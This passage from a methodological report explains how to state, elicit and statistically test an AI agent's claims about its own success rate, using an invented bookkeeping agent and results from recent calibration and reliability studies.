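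| 90% | more than 99.9% | 59% | 43% |

A developer who means "at least once in five tries" can therefore say that the 30% agent can probably do the task, while a customer who needs it to work every time would say that even the 90% agent can't.

Researchers use the word "capability" for different measures. *SWE Atlas* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, uses it for pass@3 (at least one success in three attempts), whereas *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) uses it for the average success rate. Both use "reliability" for success on every attempt. The choice of measure makes a large difference. On *SWE Atlas*, many models score two to three times higher on pass@3 than on pass^3 (success on all three attempts). On 48 of the analytical tasks in *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), GLM-5.3-Flash got 54% right at least once in three attempts but 31% right all three times.

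The formulas apply to one task at a time and can mislead when applied to an average across tasks. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran agents ten times on each of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. One agent, built on DeepSWE-preview, had an average success rate of 34.4%. From that average, the formulas predict an 88% chance of at least one success in five attempts and a 0.5% chance of five successes. The measured rates were 52.9% and 15.5%. Because tasks differ in difficulty, the agent solved some nearly every time and others almost never, so retrying helped much less than the formula predicts.

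The invented bookkeeper shows what the misuse does. As before, it reconciles 95% of ordinary statements correctly and 30% of the fifth that include euro payments, or 82% on average. Raising 0.82 to the eighth power gives 20%. But if the owner picks a statement at random and has the agent reconcile it eight times, the chance of eight correct results is:

0.8 × 0.95⁸ + 0.2 × 0.30⁸ = 53%

The 20% figure is instead the chance that the agent would get eight different, randomly chosen statements right with one attempt at each, which is closer to what a firm needs to know. For twelve statements the chance is 9%, so an agent with a respectable average would seldom get through a year without a mistake. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, advise calculating pass@k and pass^k for each task before averaging over tasks.

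To estimate the measures for one task from n attempts, c of them successful, researchers count the possible groups of k attempts. C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n:

pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k ≈ C(c, k) / C(n, k)

If the bookkeeper attempts March ten times and gets it right seven times, there are 120 possible groups of three attempts. Only one contains all three failures, so pass@3 is about 99%. Thirty-five contain only successes, so pass^3 is about 29%. Cubing the observed 70% would give 34%, and Milletarì and Kundu show that this shortcut overestimates pass^3 on average.

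*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) adds the practical condition that earlier attempts must not change anything later attempts rely on. For bookkeeping, that means restoring the ledger before each attempt, so that the second doesn't start with the first one's corrections in place. Attempts can also share a hidden cause of success or failure, such as a faulty PDF reader. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) shows that pass^k is then at least as high as the formula gives, and recommends treating a large gap between the two as a sign that the attempts weren't independent.

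The best reading depends on how the user will use the results. Pass@k makes sense when a success is easy to recognise, for example when a program either passes its tests or doesn't. It is a bad fit for the invented firm, because an owner who can tell which of five reconciliations is correct has probably already done most of the reconciling. Pass^k suits a task that recurs in the same form and has to succeed every time. The firm will run the agent once on each new statement, so the average success rate suits it best, as long as everyone remembers that even an agent with a high average will soon make a mistake.

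### The parts of a testable claim

A minimum success rate removes only some of the vagueness. The table lists the parts that a testable claim needs, with an entry for the invented bookkeeper and the problem caused by leaving each part out.

| Part | Invented bookkeeper's entry | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Agent version and tools | Version 1.0.0, with its PDF reader and ledger tool | After a failure, the developer can say that another version would have succeeded |
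| Rule for the category | All of this firm's month-end files, including those with euro payments | Anyone can dismiss a failure as not a normal bank statement |
| Inputs allowed | One month's statement as a PDF and the matching ledger, up to 200 statement lines | A tester can make the agent fail with huge files, or make it pass with tiny ones |
| Help and time allowed | No help, one attempt, 30 minutes | An agent that asks the owner about every difficult line counts as a success |
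| Success criterion | Every mismatch found, and no false ones reported | A tidy report counts as a success |
| Minimum rate | 90% of files | No number of failures is enough to refute the claim |
| Comparison standard | A fixed bar, not a human's score | One side can judge the agent against perfection and the other against a tired bookkeeper |
| Expiry date | 30 June 2027, or any earlier change to the agent | People go on citing an old result for a different agent |

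The claim has to name the harness as well as the model. Bjarnason and colleagues ran Devstral-2 in two harnesses, and it solved 63.5% of the tasks in the first and 34.9% in the second. A claim that Devstral-2 solves at least half of such tasks would therefore be true in only the first harness.

Whether a claim is true can also depend on the rule for what the category includes. At the success rates assumed for the invented bookkeeper, a claim of at least 90% success is true if the category excludes statements with euro payments (95%) and false if it includes them (82%). A developer could honestly make the narrower claim, but the owner would then know to send statements with euro payments to an accountant. Without a rule, the developer can advertise the broader category and, if challenged, say the claim covered only the narrower one.

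Limits on the input matter because an agent may be good at small tasks and bad at large ones of the same kind. *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) tested models on a family of ordering problems that researchers can keep making harder. Strong models did reasonably well within a limited range of complexity but failed to meet the standard across the family. The 200-line limit narrows the bookkeeping claim, but without it the claim would probably be false for any agent.

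An agent's success can also depend on the format of its input. If the bank might change its date format, the claim should cover both formats. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) proposes testing whether an agent still works after harmless changes, such as a new date format or reordered fields. It also proposes making the agent's tools fail on purpose. In the paper's tests of 15 models, recent gains in capability had brought only small improvements in reliability.

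The success criterion has to rule out trivial ways of passing. An agent could satisfy "finds every mismatch" by flagging all 200 lines of a file. The criterion also has to specify whether accuracy is measured per line or per file. If an agent handles each line correctly 99.9% of the time and its errors are independent, it will get an entire 200-line file right only 0.999²⁰⁰, or 82%, of the time. Its developer could truthfully advertise 99.9% accuracy even though the agent would fail a test that requires 90% of files to be entirely correct.

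A comparison with a human worker needs more detail than a fixed bar, because the agent and the person have to work under similar conditions. Millière and Rathkopf describe a study in which people seemed better than language models at handling deeply nested sentences. The people had received instructions, training and feedback, but the models had not. When another researcher gave the models a few examples, they did as well as people or better. If the hypothetical firm compares the agent with its part-time bookkeeper, who knows every supplier, it should give the agent the list of suppliers or acknowledge that the two are doing different jobs.

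With these parts, the invented agent's claim becomes "I can reconcile at least 90% of month-end files of up to 200 lines, finding every mismatch, in 30 minutes and without help." The table's other entries should accompany it as written conditions. An operator could put them in the skill's description on an A2A agent card.

This sentence is longer and less attractive than "I can reconcile your bank statements", and it covers less, but the owner and the developer can agree on what would show it to be false. If the agent's true success rate under these conditions is 82%, the claim is false, even though the agent gets most files right. A few failures are compatible with a true claim, so the test needs enough files to tell a true claim from a false one.

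### Who sets the bar, and when

Agents often don't give a minimum rate, so someone else has to choose one. The person who will rely on the work is usually best placed to choose it, because they know how much a mistake would matter. The *Abilities* entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a view on which whether a "can" sentence is true depends on the context in which someone says it. If a thief has taken Jane's bike, "Jane can ride her bike" may be true in a conversation about her skills and false in one about how she will get home. On this view, the purpose of the conversation helps set the standard that a "can" claim has to meet.

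The invented firm's owner could use costs to work out the minimum success rate to require. Suppose an accountant charges $30 per file and makes no mistakes, while the agent costs $5 per file and each file it gets wrong costs an average of $200 to correct. If p is the agent's success rate, its expected cost per file is 5 + 200 × (1 − p) dollars, which equals the accountant's $30 when p is 87.5%. Requiring 90% leaves a small margin. At 82%, the agent would cost $41 per file, more than the accountant. A firm whose mistakes cost less to correct could reasonably set a lower minimum for the same agent.

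If a firm's owner sets the required success rate at 90%, a failed test shows that the agent isn't good enough for that firm, but not that its original claim was false, since the agent never promised 90%. A test of the agent's own claim requires the agent to name or accept a rate beforehand. The developer could also commit to a rate, but it has an interest in choosing one the agent will easily meet, so the owner should still check whether that rate is useful.

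Whoever sets the pass mark should write it down before anyone sees the results. Otherwise, if the agent gets 43 of 50 files right, or 86%, a developer who wants to sell it can say that 85% was always a sensible standard, and an owner who regrets the purchase can say 90%. Both may believe it. If people can choose the pass mark after seeing the score, the test can't show the claim to be false, which was the problem with the original wording.

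The other parts of the claim need to be set before the test for the same reason. After seeing the errors, the developer might propose ignoring mismatches of less than a dollar or excluding files with poor scans. Either rule might be fair for the next test. The choice of measure leaves even more room to change the claim afterward, since the DeepSWE-preview agent's results could be accurately reported as 53%, 34% or 16%, depending on the measure.

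Even with a single measure, an agent's score can vary by chance from run to run. Bjarnason and colleagues found that ten full runs of the Devstral-2 agent in its better harness gave scores from 61.8% to 65.0%. A developer who had promised 64% could repeat the test until the agent passed and report only that run. The advance agreement should therefore also include the number of runs and how to combine their results.

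## Asking the agent for its self-assessment

After the firm and the developer agree on the test conditions, they need the agent's own estimate of how often it will succeed. A review, *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication* (2025), distinguishes explicit methods, which ask a model how confident it is, from implicit ones, which estimate its confidence from other evidence, such as the probabilities it gave to the words of its answer. The customer of a commercial agent usually can't see those probabilities, so the practical option is to ask. The answer can depend a good deal on the form of the question.

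### Six forms of question

Suppose every question to the invented bookkeeper starts with the conditions from its written claim, so that "these files" means the same thing in each wording below.

| Form | Sample wording for the invented bookkeeper |
|---|---|
| Yes or no | "Would you get at least 90% of these files entirely right? Answer yes or no." |
| Rating scale | "How likely are you to get one of these files entirely right? Choose one of ten labels, from 'No chance' (0–10%) to 'Almost certain' (90–100%)." |
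| Success rate | "What percentage of these files would you get entirely right?" |
| Expected count | "The firm will pick 50 of these files at random. How many would you get entirely right?" |
| Choice between two kinds of work | "Would you get a larger share right on these files or on the same firm's monthly payroll?" |
| Offer | "You gain 1 point for each file you get entirely right and lose 9 for each one you get wrong. Do you accept this work or decline it?" |

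Most customers would ask a yes-or-no question anyway, and the answer is easy to record. The question needs the 90% figure because a "yes" would otherwise be as vague as the original "I can". The firm can then repeat the question at 70%, 80% and 95% to find where the agent switches from yes to no. It should also ask the reverse ("Would you get more than 10% of these files wrong?"), because an agent that says yes to both is just agreeing with whatever it is asked.

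Rating scales suit people who find percentages unnatural, but the labels need numbers attached because "likely" can mean 60% to one reader and 90% to another. The table uses the ten labels from *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), each tied to a range of ten percentage points. In the paper, the model rates an answer it has already given, so the bookkeeping version uses a different question. The top label, "Almost certain", is too broad for this firm. It covers both an agent that gets 91% of files right, which has a 32% chance of getting through twelve without a mistake, and one that gets 99% right, which has an 89% chance.

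Asking for a success rate gives the firm a number it can compare directly with the test result, but the number may be less precise than it looks. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) had eleven models guess a person's age at death from their sex and current age, then state the chance that the guess was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. Chat models gave rounded figures 91% of the time and reasoning models 61%, so "90%" might mean little more than "high". The stated chances also changed too little with difficulty. They averaged 34% for guesses within one year, when the true chance, from US life tables, was about 10%. Across all six question sets, the models averaged 88% confidence and 79% accuracy, though they were underconfident on the easy sets. The study covered confidence in single answers, and newer models have replaced the ones tested,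 but a bookkeeping agent that says "90%" about every category would fit the pattern.

The firm could also ask the agent for a range that it is 90% sure contains its success rate. People tend to make such ranges too narrow, an error that the psychologists Moore and Healy call overprecision. A narrow range from an agent isn't evidence that the agent can estimate its success rate accurately.

Asking the agent how many files in a batch it expects to handle correctly gives it a concrete batch to consider, and may prompt it to allow for a few awkward files among the ordinary ones. The batch should be fairly large, because a count out of ten can only express a success rate in steps of ten percentage points.

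The firm can ask the agent which of two kinds of work it does better, which helps when the agent rates itself at 90% for everything. The firm should ask with the options in both orders, in case the agent favours whichever comes first. The answer doesn't show how good the agent is at either kind of work, since an agent that picks bank statements over payroll may be bad at both.

The offer builds in a cost for overclaiming. If p is the agent's chance of getting a file right, its expected score per file is:

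p − 9(1 − p) = 10p − 9

If an agent would gain 1 point for success and lose 9 for failure, and it is trying to score points, it should accept the offer only if it expects to succeed more than 90% of the time. For any other threshold b, the loss for a failure should be b / (1 − b) points for each point gained, which is 4 points for a threshold of 80%. An agent that accepts at a loss of 4 and declines at a loss of 9 has implied that its success rate is between 80% and 90%. The paid-contract experiment by Barkan and colleagues used offers of this kind for single tasks. However, the points are hypothetical, so the agent has nothing at stake, and it might decline because it has learned to sound cautious about other people's money.

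### Stable answers that don't match performance

An agent that gives the same answer every time doesn't necessarily know what it's talking about. Jackson, Jensen and colleagues (2025) present evidence of this in *Simulated Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*. They gave ten models the General Self-Efficacy Scale, a questionnaire that psychologists use to measure how well people think they can cope with difficulties. The model rates ten statements, such as "When I am confronted with a problem, I can usually find several solutions", from 1 ("Not at all true") to 4 ("Exactly true"), so totals run from 10 to 40.

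Each model filled in the scale under four conditions. In one it had no task beforehand. In the others it first answered three maths questions, answered three common-sense questions, or wrote three summaries (of an interview, a news story and a medical note). The researchers ran each of the 400 combinations of model, condition and statement three times, with memory of earlier conversations switched off. In 380 of them (95%), the model gave the same score all three times. Changing the order of the statements left the total score unchanged in 39 of 40 cases.

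The table shows total scores for six of the models.

| Model | No task | After maths | After common sense | After summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 31 | 31 | 31 | 31 |
| GPT-5 | 27 | 30 | 30 | 26 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 26 | 24 | 24 | 26 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 18 | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| Qwen3-30B | 10 | 30 | 26 | 27 |
| Qwen3-4B | 29 | 19 | 31 | 17 |

These scores did not match the models' accuracy. All ten models answered every maths and common-sense question correctly, yet their totals after the maths ranged from 18 to 31. Accuracy on the summaries ranged from 33% to 100%. Grok 4, which rated itself highest overall, left key details out of two of its three summaries, while Gemini 2.5 Flash had a problem with at most one.

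Jackson and colleagues conclude that the scores mostly reflect a model's style of communication, and the models' explanations suggest the same. Qwen3-30B gave itself the lowest possible total when it had seen no task, and its explanation was that ideas such as "effort" don't apply to a computer program. The lowest-rated statement across the models was about getting one's way when someone objects, which at least eight of the ten models scored 1. A model might well avoid claiming that regardless of its abilities.

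So a stable answer may not be accurate. If the hypothetical bookkeeper answers 90% in twenty separate sessions, the owner learns only that its answer is consistent. Repeating the question is still useful, because an answer that jumps from 60% to 95% between sessions can't be a good guide.

The study is weaker evidence about whether self-assessments are ever valid. It had only three questions for each of three types of task, and every model got full marks on two of the types. Those two could not have shown a link between self-rating and accuracy even if one existed, so the comparison rests on three summaries. The scale also asks about coping with life in general, and there is no strong reason to expect the answers to predict how well a model summarizes a medical note. A question about specific work, such as work with bank files, might better predict how well a model does that work.

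There is more recent evidence that stated confidence can depend more on which model is answering than on whether the answer is right. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested six models on identifying which answer a 17-year-old had written. Average stated confidence ranged from about 62% to 88% depending on the model, and DeepSeek V4's was rarely far from 88%. Claude Fable 5 was slightly more confident when it was right (a correlation of 0.12, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one). Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.5 and the much older GPT-4o were more confident when they were wrong. The task is unusual, and models may do better on work with clearer clues.

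### Predicting a score and estimating it afterwards

*Quantifying uncert-AI-nty* (Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2025) used the expected-count form. In three of its five experiments, people and chatbots predicted how many items they would get right in a round and, afterwards, estimated how many they had got right. One experiment had 20 quick sketches to identify, another had 22 two-choice trivia questions, and the third had 30 two-choice questions about an unnamed university, based on data that was not online. Each chatbot did the sketch test 30 times and each of the other two tests 100 times. The table gives the averages.

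| Test | Who | Predicted before | Actual score | Estimated after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 sketches | People | 13.10 | 12.38 | 12.87 |
| | ChatGPT-4 | 13.23 | 12.50 | 16.07 |
| | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 10.03 | 0.93 | 14.40 |
| 22 trivia questions | People | 11.15 | 11.52 | 9.69 |
| | ChatGPT-4o | 17.14 | 13.81 | 17.21 |
| | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 14.76 | 9.82 | 16.47 |
| | Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 14.11 | 16.16 | 15.06 |
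| | Claude Haiku 3.5 | 14.76 | 13.16 | 13.69 |
| 30 university questions | People | 17.96 | 15.45 | 16.72 |
| | ChatGPT-4o | 22.69 | 16.30 | 22.92 |
| | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 17.75 | 16.68 | 20.24 |
| | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 18.94 | 19.28 | 20.26 |
| | Claude Haiku 3.5 | 18.04 | 14.10 | 17.48 |

Most of the chatbots predicted scores that were too high, but Claude Sonnet predicted scores that were too low in both tests it took, by about two questions on the trivia. Gemini 1.5 Flash did worst, identifying on average fewer than one sketch in 20 but afterwards estimating that it had got more than 14 right.

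Doing the work first didn't reliably make estimates more accurate. People's estimates became more accurate after the sketches, but ChatGPT's and Gemini's became less accurate. Claude Haiku's improved in both of its tests, and Claude Sonnet's improved in one and got worse in the other.

ChatGPT-4o's trivia predictions were also stable but wrong. Over the 100 runs, they had a standard deviation of less than one question but were more than three questions too high on average. People's predictions varied about four times as much but were nearly right on average.

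Newer models have replaced all of these, so the size of the errors is weak evidence about agents in late 2026. The predictions also weren't purely general claims, because everyone first did a short practice round and saw the correct answers. That practice makes Gemini's prediction of ten sketches out of twenty harder to excuse.

A model may be more confident in an answer simply because the answer is its own. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) asked models how likely each of the four options in a multiple-choice question was to be correct. Only one can be correct, so the four probabilities should add up to 100%. When the prompt presented the options as the model's own answers, the total averaged between about 198% and 315%, depending on the method for measuring confidence. When it presented them as the user's answers, the total averaged between 135% and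 243%. This is one reason to ask the invented bookkeeper for its estimate before it has reconciled anything.

### Item by item or in total

*Probabilistic Mental Models* (Gigerenzer, Hoffrage and Kleinbölting, 1991) gives an older argument for asking about totals. In its experiment, 80 German students answered two-choice questions and rated their confidence in each answer. After every 50 questions, they also estimated how many of the 50 they had got right. On a set of general-knowledge questions, their average confidence was 66.7% but they got 52.9% right, so they were overconfident by 13.8 percentage points. Their estimated totals for the same questions were more accurate, only about one question in 50 too low.

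Individual guesses were less accurate than the average suggests, since 44 students guessed too low a total and 35 too high. Guessed totals were also not always more accurate than confidence in single answers. When the students had to say which of two West German cities was larger, with the cities drawn at random from all those of more than 100,000 people, their confidence in single answers was almost exactly right (70.8% against 71.7% correct), but they guessed totals about nine out of 50 too low.

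Gigerenzer and colleagues explain this by saying that people draw on different experience for the two judgments. To judge one pair of cities, a student uses clues such as which city has a team in the top football league. These clues work well for cities in general but less well for quiz questions, because quiz setters like tricky cases. To estimate a total, the student thinks back to earlier quizzes, which had many tricky questions. The estimate is then accurate for another tricky quiz but too low for a random sample of questions. Another proposed explanation is that people estimating a total forget that guessing gets half of two-choice questions right.

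Neither explanation obviously applies to an agent. The invented bookkeeper has no memory of past reconciliations, and blind guessing would get almost no file entirely right. The students also estimated their totals after answering, whereas an agent makes a general claim about its ability before doing any work.

As of early December 2026, no published test of this contrast on current agents was known. Cash and colleagues collected both kinds of estimate but didn't compare them in their main results. The closest experiment, in *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* (Xu, Wen and colleagues, 2025), used three older chat models. It compared several ways of asking, three of which are relevant here. In the first, the model answered a question and gave its confidence in that answer. In the second, it answered ten questions and estimated how many it had got right. In the third, it read ten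 questions and, without answering them, estimated how many it could get right. The researchers collected its answers separately.

The table gives the calibration error, which is the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy after grouping answers with similar confidence. Lower values are better.

| Questions | Model | Confidence in each answer | Count, with answers | Count, without answering |
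|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert physics | Llama 3 70B | 47.0 | 45.6 | 16.7 |
| | Claude 3 Sonnet | 55.6 | 65.0 | 16.7 |
| | GPT-4o | 43.4 | 32.2 | 21.1 |
| College biology | Llama 3 70B | 1.4 | 5.0 | 17.1 |
| | Claude 3 Sonnet | 4.2 | 7.9 | 17.1 |
| | GPT-4o | 4.0 | 5.0 | 3.6 |

On the physics questions, which the models mostly got wrong, asking for a count while they were still answering helped GPT-4o, made almost no difference to Llama and made Claude worse. Asking for the count without having them answer first helped all three, so most of the benefit seems to have come from separating the estimate from the work. On the biology questions, which the models got right about nine times in ten, the count without answering was much worse for two of them. Xu and colleagues report that models tend to underestimate themselves on easy material. The models could read the questions in all these tests,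 which is quite different from making a claim about files the agent hasn't been shown.

A study by the psychologist Don Moore may soon provide more evidence on models' estimates of their own scores. People and language models guessed how others had answered a survey, then estimated how well they and others had done. The Social Science Prediction Platform, which describes the study in *Overconfidence in people and Large Language Models*, took forecasts of its results until 30 November 2026.

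### A case of understatement

Studies more often find overconfidence, but in a small, informal experiment with multiplication, a model greatly underestimated its ability. An independent researcher gave Claude Opus 4.5 twelve problems to solve by hand, ranging from 3-digit to 14-digit pairs of numbers, and asked for its confidence in each. The model solved the first four and gave up on the rest, which it had rated at 3% or less. The researcher then told it to attempt every problem, using two methods that had to agree. It got all twelve right, though it still put its chances on the harder half below 1%. On ten more problems with 15-digit numbers, it stated 15% confidence and got all of them right.

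The model's stated confidence also changed with the request. When the researcher asked only for an assessment of problems with 9-digit numbers, the model reported 0.1% confidence. When the researcher asked it to give its confidence and then prove it, the model reported between 15% and 25% for the same problems.

The evidence is thin. The researcher ran each condition four times, dropped the most unusual run and averaged the other three, which could hide a failure. In some prompts, the researcher also encouraged the model by saying that another copy of it had solved everything. The model's low estimates were reasonable enough for the first request, since it did give up, and were badly wrong only for an attempt with better instructions. A firm that asked the model about the bare task would have sent this work to someone else, when a few extra lines of instruction would have been enough for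 the model to do it.

### An asking procedure

These results suggest a cheap procedure for the invented firm, which it should finish before the agent sees any of the test files.

1. Question the version of the agent that the test will use, with the same tools and instructions. The multiplication case shows how much the instructions can matter.
2. Write at least three wordings in different forms, and choose one in advance as the source of the claim to test. As a control, put the same questions about AI agents in general.
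3. Start a fresh session for each question, with memory off, and ask only one question in it. *Judged in Company* (2026) found that when models graded five items in one prompt, between 9% and 16% of their decisions differed from those they made on single items, and with fifty items it was 12% to 23%. Grading isn't self-assessment, and in a pilot by Jackson and colleagues three OpenAI models gave similar scores whether the statements came together or in separate sessions. But separate sessions cost little.
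4. Describe the category in words and show no sample tasks. Three maths questions were enough to move Qwen3-30B from 10 to 30 on the self-efficacy scale, and a sample file would turn the general claim into something closer to a forecast about that file.
5. Don't encourage the agent or ask whether it's sure. When Jackson and colleagues asked such follow-up questions, Gemma 3 27B cut one of its totals from 21 to 10 after three of them.
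6. Ask each wording at least ten times.
7. Record every answer, including refusals, with the date and the agent's version. Give a copy to both the owner and the developer before the test starts.
8. Report the spread of answers for each wording as well as the middle one.

Suppose the invented bookkeeper gives these answers, with ten sessions for each wording.

| Wording | Middle answer | Spread |
|---|---|---|
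| Success rate | 92% | 85% to 95% |
| Expected count out of 50 | 43 (86%) | 40 to 46 (80% to 92%) |
| At least 90% right? | Yes | 7 yes, 3 no |
| Offer with a loss of 9 points | Decline | 4 accept, 6 decline |

The agent's answer is above the firm's 90% bar when it is asked for a percentage and below it when asked for a count, so a developer who chose the wording after seeing the answers could choose whether the agent appears to meet the bar. If the firm chose the percentage question in advance, the claim to test is 92%, and the report should give the other three rows beside it. The spread from 85% to 95% shows how much the agent's answers vary and is not a margin of error around its true success rate, which could be 60%.

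## Running the test and deciding how many tasks are enough

The hypothetical agent estimates its success rate at 92% and claims in writing that the rate is at least 90%. If the true rate is below 90%, both figures are wrong, so the owner can test them together by testing the 90% figure. The arithmetic is fairly simple. Most of the mistakes that could make the result misleading happen earlier, in choosing the files and grading the work.

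### Choosing the files

Before anyone opens a file, the owner and the developer write down how many files the agent will attempt, how many failures will lead them to reject the claim, and what happens in awkward cases such as a crash. They also need to agree whether the claim stands until the results refute it or counts as unproven until the results support it. These two rules call for different numbers of files.

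Suppose the firm has five years of month-end files, 60 in all, and an accountant has already reconciled every one. Software picks 20 of them at random. A developer who chose the files could pick clean scans, and even an honest owner might pick the months that are easiest to remember, which are probably the ones that caused trouble. The probability calculations below also assume the files were drawn at random.

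About a fifth of the firm's files include euro payments, so a random sample of 20 will usually contain around four of them, but it might contain one or eight. The owner could instead draw four files at random from those with euro payments and 16 from the rest. At the success rates assumed earlier for the invented agent, this cuts the standard error of the result from 8.6 to 6.3 percentage points. The simple formulas below would then somewhat overstate the uncertainty.

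A high score on someone else's benchmark can't replace a sample of the firm's own work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. None met Epoch's standard for an employee, including the two that lead its general capabilities index.

### Why the files have to be fresh

A language model's training data may have included published bookkeeping exercises and their answers, so it could get an exercise right without being able to reconcile a new file. Familiar problems may also distort a model's assessment of its own abilities, as Kale argued in *Mirage of Mastery* at the 2026 conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI.

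Kale had four models write tasks they were sure they could do, 34 in each of four fields, and then confirm that they could do them. Software made three altered versions of each task. It replaced technical terms with equivalent ones, translated the instructions into German, French or Spanish, changed the numbers by about 15% and reordered lists. Subject experts removed versions that had become harder. The model that wrote the original then had to solve each remaining version or declare it infeasible. The table shows how often each model declared these versions infeasible.

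| Model | All fields | Science | Technology | Engineering | Medicine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 79% | 85% | 82% | 66% | 84% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 79% | 83% | 88% | 64% | 79% |
| Mistral Large 24.11 | 58% | 96% | 42% | 55% | 40% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 46% | 73% | 31% | 37% | 42% |

Kale concludes that the models' confidence came from memorised problems. The results fit that explanation but don't establish it, because Kale counted changed verdicts, not correct solutions. The altered tasks were still feasible, so a model that turned one down may have been underrating its ability on the new version rather than overrating it on the old one. The models also judged the two versions under different prompts, which could account for some of the changes. Kale's second measure is how much a model's verdicts vary among versions of a task, but its figures are inconsistent, because Claude's overall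 score of 0.32 is lower than its score in any of the four fields.

All four models are now old, and newer ones may be more consistent. Still, it is hard to trust a model's claim that it can solve a textbook problem if changing the names and numbers so often reverses that claim.

The invented firm's statements make good test material because nobody has published them. The owner has to restore each ledger to its state before the accountant's corrections, or the agent will find the answers in it. If the developer uses the failures to improve the agent, the next test needs new files. Benchmark builders have the same problem. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026), a benchmark of how well models design experiments, withholds its tasks to keep them out of training data.

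### Grading, counting and publishing

The grader shouldn't know what the agent claimed or how many failures it would take to reject the claim. Someone who knows that a fifth failure would lead to the product's rejection may grade a borderline file leniently. For bookkeeping, software can do most of the grading by comparing the agent's list of mismatches with the one the accountant made before the test. Some cases still need judgment, such as when the agent reports one duplicated payment as two errors. Two people should grade these separately and settle any disagreement before anyone adds up the score.

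Every attempt counts toward the result. Under the invented agent's written claim, the agent fails a task if it runs past 30 minutes, asks the owner for help or refuses. The rules can allow a repeat after a power cut at the firm, since that isn't the agent's fault, as long as that exception is written down beforehand.

A recent security test shows why interrupted runs need a rule. The UK government's AI Security Institute had models attack a simulated company network. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that it finished, but an infrastructure problem cut a twelfth short. Its score is 100% if the interrupted run doesn't count and 92% if it counts as a failure. Leaving that run out seems fair because the problem was unrelated to the model. It would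 be less fair if the developer decided after each failure whether the cause was unrelated.

Finally, the firm publishes all the results, including those from failed and abandoned tests. It can leave out the private bank statements and give the outcome for each file. Without this rule, a weak agent can pass by repeating the test. An agent that succeeds on 70% of files has about a 24% chance of passing the 20-file test described next. If its developer runs five such tests on separate samples, the agent has a 74% chance of passing at least one, and the developer may tell customers only about that one.

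### Twenty files against a claim of 90%

If the invented agent's true success rate is exactly 90%, each file has a 10% chance of failure. The chance of exactly k failures in 20 files is:

C(20, k) × 0.1^k × 0.9^(20 − k)

For zero to four failures, this gives 12.2%, 27.0%, 28.5%, 19.0% and 9.0%, which add up to 95.7%, so the chance of five or more is 4.3%. A firm that rejects the claim at five or more failures will wrongly reject a true 90% claim about one time in 23. If the true rate is above 90%, the firm will make that mistake less often. Rejecting at four or more failures would raise the error rate to 13%, which is too high for a test at the usual 5% level.

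The test also has to catch false claims. An agent with a true success rate of 70% will fail on five or more of the 20 files about 76% of the time. At 82%, the rate in the earlier examples, it will do so only 28% of the time, so a 20-file test would usually miss an agent that would have cost the invented firm more than its accountant. The table shows how detection improves with more files.

| Files | Failures that reject "at least 90%" | Chance of rejecting a true 90% | Chance of catching 82% | Chance of catching 70% |
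|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5 | 4.3% | 28% | 76% |
| 50 | 10 | 2.5% | 41% | 96% |
| 100 | 16 | 4.0% | 74% | over 99.9% |
| 200 | 28 | 4.3% | 94% | over 99.9% |

The number of files needed therefore depends on how large an error matters. Twenty files will usually expose an agent that is much worse than it claims. Telling 82% from 90% with any confidence takes a hundred or more, and the invented firm has only 60. It could borrow files from other firms, but then it would be testing a claim about a different category of work.

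Suppose the invented agent reconciles 14 of its 20 files correctly. An agent that is right 90% of the time would do this badly or worse only 1.1% of the time (0.4% for a 92% agent), so the firm rejects the claim. The 1.1% is the chance that a 90% agent would produce such a poor result, not the chance that the claim is true.

The observed rate is 70%, but 20 files are too few to estimate the true rate precisely. The exact 95% interval runs from 45.7% to 88.1%. At a true rate of 45.7%, the agent would have a 2.5% chance of getting 14 or more files right, and at 88.1% it would have a 2.5% chance of getting 14 or fewer. The interval excludes 90% but includes 82%, so the firm knows that the agent is worse than it claimed, but not by how much. The owner should report the interval along with the verdict, because "failed the test" alone could suggest that the agent hardly ever works.

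The verdict also depends on just two files, so the rules on grading and counting can easily matter more than the choice of statistical formula. If a lenient grader had passed two of the six failures, leaving four in 20, the test would not have rejected the claim. Nor would it have done so if the developer had dropped two failures as technical problems, because an agent with a 90% success rate fails on four or more of 18 files about 10% of the time.

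### What a pass supports

If the invented agent had failed on four of the 20 files, the test would not have rejected the claim of a 90% success rate, but 16 correct out of 20 is weak evidence for that claim. The exact confidence interval for this result runs from 56% to 94%. An owner who wants positive support for the claim needs a test that presumes the agent falls short of 90% unless the results show otherwise.

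The simplest way is to require a run of files with no failures. An agent with a true success rate of p gets n files in a row right with probability pⁿ. The firm picks n so that an agent right at the limit would have at most a 5% chance of doing so:

pⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(p)

For p = 0.9 this gives 28.4, which rounds up to 29 files, so 29 successes without a failure support "at least 90%" at 95% confidence. Supporting "at least 95%" takes 59. Twenty successes out of twenty support only "at least 86%".

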